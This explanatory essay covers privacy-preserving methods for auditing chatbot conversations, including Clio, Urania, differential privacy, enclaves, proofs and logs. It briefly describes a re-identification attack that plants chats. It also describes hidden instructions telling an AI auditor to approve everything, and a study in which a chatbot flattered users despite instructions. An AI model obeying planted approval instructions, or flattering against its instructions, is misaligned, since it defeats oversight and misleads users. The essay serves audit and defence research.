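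Testers also need legal protection. A provider's terms may forbid automated use, false ages or attempts to obtain harmful replies, all of which an audit may require. A tester who gets a chatbot to write sexual material about an invented child could also break the criminal law in some countries. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies protect good-faith researchers from legal action and from losing their accounts. But an attacker may send exactly the same messages as a researcher. The proposal suggests reviewing researchers in advance or, at the least, when one objects to an unfair suspension. If the provider reviews them in advance, their accounts are no longer secret. A regulator could instead keep its own list of approved testers and identify a tester to the provider only after the provider suspends that tester's account.

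## Can real conversations be audited without anyone reading them?

Test accounts show what a chatbot can say, but not how often it harms real users. In the copyright case against OpenAI, 20 million private conversations yielded a single count, which the company puts at 24 cases of word-for-word copying. A regulator might want a similar count for another harm, such as how many teenagers a chatbot encouraged to hide self-harm from their parents. Several methods can produce such counts without letting people read the conversations, though software still processes every conversation in the sample.

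### Clio's automated summaries

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn how people use Claude without having its staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. **Extract.** An AI model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
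2. **Cluster.** A program converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups similar answers.
3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Describe.** A larger model reads some of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary. Another model removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

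An analyst can learn that many people ask Claude to interpret their dreams, but not what anyone dreamed.

Clio recovered the mix of topics in 19,476 invented chats with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. A privacy check on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. Although Clio was designed to avoid human readers, Anthropic's staff read 200 real conversations to check the model's answers and found that 96 per cent of the answers were accurate.

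Clio can also help find mistakes in a provider's safety software. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged each group of conversations with how worrying another AI model rated it. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and questions about monsters in Dungeons & Dragons, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A regulator could use the same comparison to look for gaps in a crisis classifier, although the AI model's ratings can be wrong too.

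Dropping small groups protects privacy, but it also hides rare harms. If a chatbot told eight children to keep secrets from their parents, those conversations could disappear from the results. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

### Outside researchers

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR, design studies using Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that the teams received totals and descriptions of groups of conversations, but not the conversations themselves. The teams were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated tasks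 that affected others or were hard to undo.

This is more independent than a company studying itself, but Anthropic still drew the samples, ran the software and decided which results to release. It altered or withheld less than 5 per cent of the groups in each study, mostly to avoid revealing how users had got around its safeguards. A regulator investigating Anthropic would need more control over this process.

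The pilot also showed that mistakes are hard to correct when nobody can read the data. The results depended heavily on how researchers worded their questions. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that bad phrasing had distorted the answers.

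The most important warning for auditors, from Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), is that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will name one, however trivial. Conversations that show ordinary agreement can end up in a group titled "uncritical sycophancy". Clio's published accuracy figures come from sorting conversations by topic, so they don't show how well it recognises flattery or emotional dependence. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common a harm is, and any question about problems should allow the answer that nothing notable happened.

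### Can a summary reveal a person?

Clio's privacy depends on AI models following instructions to leave out private details. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of the system that contained public chats and invented medical ones. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could add chats to the data. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker identified the patient's illness from the summaries in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent by guessing without them. The risk fell as the sample grew, but with 100,000 chats, an attacker who knew five symptoms could still extract the illness with certainty for 2 per cent of patients.

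Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because an outsider wouldn't know when a study was sampling conversations or what questions it covered. It also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results. The team couldn't identify anyone, but it worked only from the published data and did not plant conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. A compulsory audit would be even easier to anticipate, since its dates and questions might be set out publicly in law.

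Kairouz works at Google and helped develop a rival to Clio, so he isn't a neutral critic. But his experiment is still a good reason to want a guarantee that holds even if an AI model fails to follow its instructions.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides such a guarantee by adding measured random noise to statistics. Take two sets of data that are identical except that one includes a particular woman's conversation. For every possible published result, the method must ensure that

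Pr(result with her conversation) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(result without it),

and the same with the two sets exchanged. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. Many systems also allow a tiny probability that the limit fails.

At ε = 0.5, *e*^ε is about 1.65, so including a user's conversation in the data can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her conversation is in the data. Seeing the result can raise that estimate to at most about 15 per cent, whatever else the neighbour knows about her.

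Now suppose an auditor wants to know how many conversations contained a forbidden reply, and the true number is 1,200. If each user can contribute *k* conversations to the count, one person can change it by at most *k*. A standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which makes small errors likely and large ones rare. The probability that the error exceeds *t* is

*e*^(−ε × *t* / *k*).

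With ε = 0.5 and one conversation per user, the chance of an error above 6 is *e*^(−3), or about 5 per cent, so if the true count is 1,200, the published count will usually be between 1,194 and 1,206. If each user can contribute 10 conversations, the noise is ten times as large, and the published count will usually be within 60 of the true one. A low limit on conversations per user keeps the noise small, but it leaves out most conversations from someone who uses the chatbot every day.

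An error of 6 hardly matters when the true count is 1,200, but it is twice the size of a true count of 3. Repeated counts also weaken the protection, because their privacy parameters add up. If an auditor publishes a count every week at ε = 0.5, a user who appears in all of them has a total ε of 26 after a year, which guarantees almost no privacy. A law that required such audits would therefore have to limit the number of counts as well as set the noise for each one.

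Google's Urania applies this method to summaries like Clio's (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The system adds noise when it forms groups of conversations and again when it measures their size. An AI model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's summary from the most common keywords without seeing any conversations. The privacy guarantee covers only the published summaries, so it doesn't limit what Google can do with the chats on its servers.

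Google has used Urania on real users' data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images without looking at any prompts or pictures. The total privacy parameter was at most 0.04, which is very strict, but the guarantee applies to each conversation separately. For someone with 50 conversations in the sample, the combined guarantee weakens to 50 × 0.04 = 2, which allows that person's data to make a result up to about seven times as likely.

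An auditor usually has specific questions, while Clio and Urania are designed for exploring data. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of questions and produces a differentially private artificial table with patterns similar to those in the real conversations. An auditor could use such a table to check whether harmful replies are more common in long chats or among younger users, without going back to the conversations. SHIP is a research prototype and still has difficulty with long conversations that keep changing topic.

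### A classifier inside a sealed server

Differential privacy limits what an audit's published results reveal about any one person, but someone still has to run the audit on readable chats. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a server like the one WhatsApp's Incognito Chat uses, could hide those chats from both the auditor and the provider's staff. The auditor would write a classifier and publish its code. The provider would send encrypted conversations into the enclave, where the classifier would label them, and only totals with random noise added would come out.

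Google already does something similar with Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) describe the system in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. When users opt in, their phones encrypt some transcripts and upload them. An enclave releases the decryption keys only to approved software running in other enclaves, where a small AI model sorts the transcripts by topic. Google receives totals with a privacy parameter of 1. The system can also use a model to grade Recorder's automatic summaries, which is closer to what a safety auditor would need.

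As with Incognito Chat, the phone checks the software against a public log. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe the remaining risks. Users must trust the chip's maker not to collude with Google, and trust Google to delete the uploads on schedule, which outsiders can't verify. The length of encrypted data, or the time taken to process it, may also reveal something about its contents.

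Researchers regularly discover new weaknesses in enclaves, so in May Gascón and Raykova (2026) announced a further safeguard in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*. Phones encrypt their numbers so that a server can add them up without decrypting any one phone's contribution. Google plans to use this to measure how well Android's safety classifiers work on people's phones. The method suits numbers that a phone has already calculated, but a server that has to classify a conversation still needs the readable text.

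*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a prototype in which an AI auditor inside an enclave examines private files and releases only yes-or-no answers and a signed record of its work. The files' owner could hide instructions in them telling the auditor to approve everything, but the record would preserve evidence of this. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes another prototype, in which an outside auditor checks an AI agent's planned actions while they remain encrypted. The user's side keeps the key and decides whether to let each action go ahead.

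### Proofs and logs of the version in use

An auditor also has to know which version of the product a total covers, and whether the provider used a safer version for the audit.

A provider could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, then prove that this model produced a particular reply. A zero-knowledge proof, which can also show that someone is an adult without revealing their birth date, would let the provider keep both the conversation and the model's weights secret. The provider could prove in the same way that it had applied a stated safety filter. These proofs would not show that the model or the filter was any good.

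These proofs need a lot of computing. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing AI services through verifiable computation, cites an earlier method called zkLLM, which took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. That is too slow to prove every reply from a large chatbot, but random checks may be enough. Suppose a provider secretly uses a different model in 1 per cent of conversations. If an auditor demands proofs for 300 random conversations, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 75 hours. The provider would have to commit to a full list of conversations before the auditor chose which to check, so that it couldn't then remove any that used the different model.

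A tamper-evident log is much cheaper. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes one that records when a provider retrains, releases or changes a model. In a common design, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ),

where H is a function that gives a completely different result if anyone changes its input. If the provider sends the latest fingerprint to a regulator every week, it can't rewrite an old entry without changing every fingerprint that follows. The log needs no user's words. But it can't show that an entry was true when the provider wrote it, or that the provider recorded every change.

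| Method | What outsiders receive | What they have to trust | Status and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | Descriptions and sizes of groups | Anthropic's sample, and AI models that leave out private details | In use; about $49 per 100,000 conversations, plus staff time |
| Urania | Noisy group sizes and summaries based on keywords | Google's sample and its handling of the chats | In use; loses detail about small groups |
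| Classifier in an enclave | Noisy totals | The chip maker, the published code and the data that goes in | In use for Recorder, with a small AI model |
| Proof of the model used | Confirmation for the replies checked | The mathematics and a complete list of conversations | Research; up to 15 minutes per run for a medium-sized model |
| Tamper-evident log | Dated changes to the product | The honesty and completeness of the entries | Prototype; modest changes to existing software |

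### Conversations that people volunteer

People can also agree to let researchers read their conversations. WildChat offered free access to OpenAI's models and published about a million of the resulting chats. Some were later removed because they were so sensitive, but copies already downloaded can't be recalled. Anthropic runs a more limited scheme in which an AI interviews volunteers about how they use AI. The company may share the interviews with outside researchers, subject to the choices participants make during the session.

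People who volunteer their transcripts are not a random sample of users. Someone who hides an attachment to a chatbot from their family probably won't donate those conversations. Donors also can't consent on behalf of the friends and relatives they write about. Participants in a research trial aren't a random sample either, but researchers can obtain complete conversations and measure how participants are doing afterwards.

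*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) used such a trial to compare a chatbot's conversations with its written instructions. Over four days, young adults thought through their career plans, either with a chatbot built on GPT-4o or by answering similar questions on a form. The audit covered all 17,930 turns of conversation from the 185 people who used the chatbot. Two people independently labelled a sample of 200 turns, and AI models that agreed well with them labelled the rest.

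A university ethics board approved the trial. The researchers searched the text for direct identifiers, found none, and published only paraphrases of the conversations. Outside the team, they shared the verbatim transcripts only with AI companies, which received the text without participants' identifiers for labelling and could keep it for up to about 30 days. So even a careful study with few human readers can create more copies of private conversations.

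In the larger of the trial's two studies, the agent mostly followed rules that are easy to check. It kept to its two-sentence limit in 72 per cent of replies and used its scripted ending in 98 per cent of sessions. It did much worse on rules about manner. It was told not to be overly agreeable, yet it praised or reassured the user in 51.7 per cent of turns, and still in about a third when brief openers such as "Great" were excluded. It was also told to ask gently challenging questions, but it challenged users in only 1.2 per cent of turns.

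These figures support Brinsa's point that a written policy against flattery reveals little about what a chatbot says. The trial also measured how the conversations affected people, which simulated users can't show. The participants the agent most often pressed to make a decision ended with the most doubt about their careers, while praise had no measurable link to any outcome. These are correlations among adults discussing careers, so they don't show that flattery is harmless to children. They do suggest that the behaviour legislators worry about most isn't always the one that causes harm.

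### What a total cannot establish

Differential privacy makes a published total almost the same whether or not it includes any one child's conversation. The total therefore can't prove what the chatbot told that child, and her family would still need the transcript. But the total could reveal a widespread pattern, or help investigators decide which behaviour to test and a court estimate the number of violations.

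The classifier's mistakes will usually distort a total much more than the privacy noise does. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations contain a forbidden reply. A classifier catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It will report 900 correct flags and 999 false ones, or 1,899 in all. An auditor who knows these error rates can correct the total. If *s* is the share of forbidden replies that the classifier catches and *f* is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, then

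true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Here, that gives (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001, which is correct. But if the classifier flags 0.15 per cent of harmless conversations and the auditor still assumes 0.1 per cent, the corrected total will be about 1,560 instead of 1,000. To measure the error rates accurately, people have to label some realistic conversations. A small number of volunteers could donate transcripts for this, which could make it unnecessary to read millions of other people's chats.

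An enclave can prove which classifier ran, but not that the provider gave it every conversation. Deleted chats will be missing for innocent reasons, and a dishonest provider could leave out the worst ones. An auditor could check for omissions with secret test accounts. Suppose 100 of them each hold one conversation about a subject that no real user would raise, and the auditor then asks for a count of conversations about it. If the noise in the count is usually below 6, a result of 40 would show that many of the test conversations never reached the classifier. This wouldn't catch a provider that removed only harmful replies, unless some of the test conversations contained such replies.

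### Using the same tool for another purpose

Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules, with some of the privacy protections switched off. Tamkin and colleagues write that these runs keep small groups, skip the final privacy check, and can link results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see the results. In one case, Clio uncovered a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned them. No single conversation had broken the rules, so the company would have struggled to find the network by examining chats one at a time.

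That is a reasonable use, but it shows that Clio's privacy depends on its settings as well as its design. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that the results contain no identifiable private information "when used for these purposes". A government could demand that Clio be run with the other settings. Research can also lead to enforcement. When the outside teams' studies revealed violations of Anthropic's rules, the company planned to share the grouped data with its enforcement staff.

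Even totals that identify nobody can harm a group. A state that bans abortion could ask how many users in each county had asked about abortion pills, then send investigators to the counties with the highest numbers. Differential privacy would hide whether any one woman had asked but still reveal the differences between counties. In 2024 Clio did not support analysis by location, which prevented this misuse. The Gemini study compared countries, but only on harmless matters such as how often people asked to change the lighting in a picture.

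A law could limit an audit to a published list of questions and forbid results that link to accounts. An enclave could enforce those limits if the approved software included the exact questions. But in Google's system for Recorder, developers can change the question they ask the AI model without changing the rules that users' phones check, because the mathematical guarantee holds whatever they ask.
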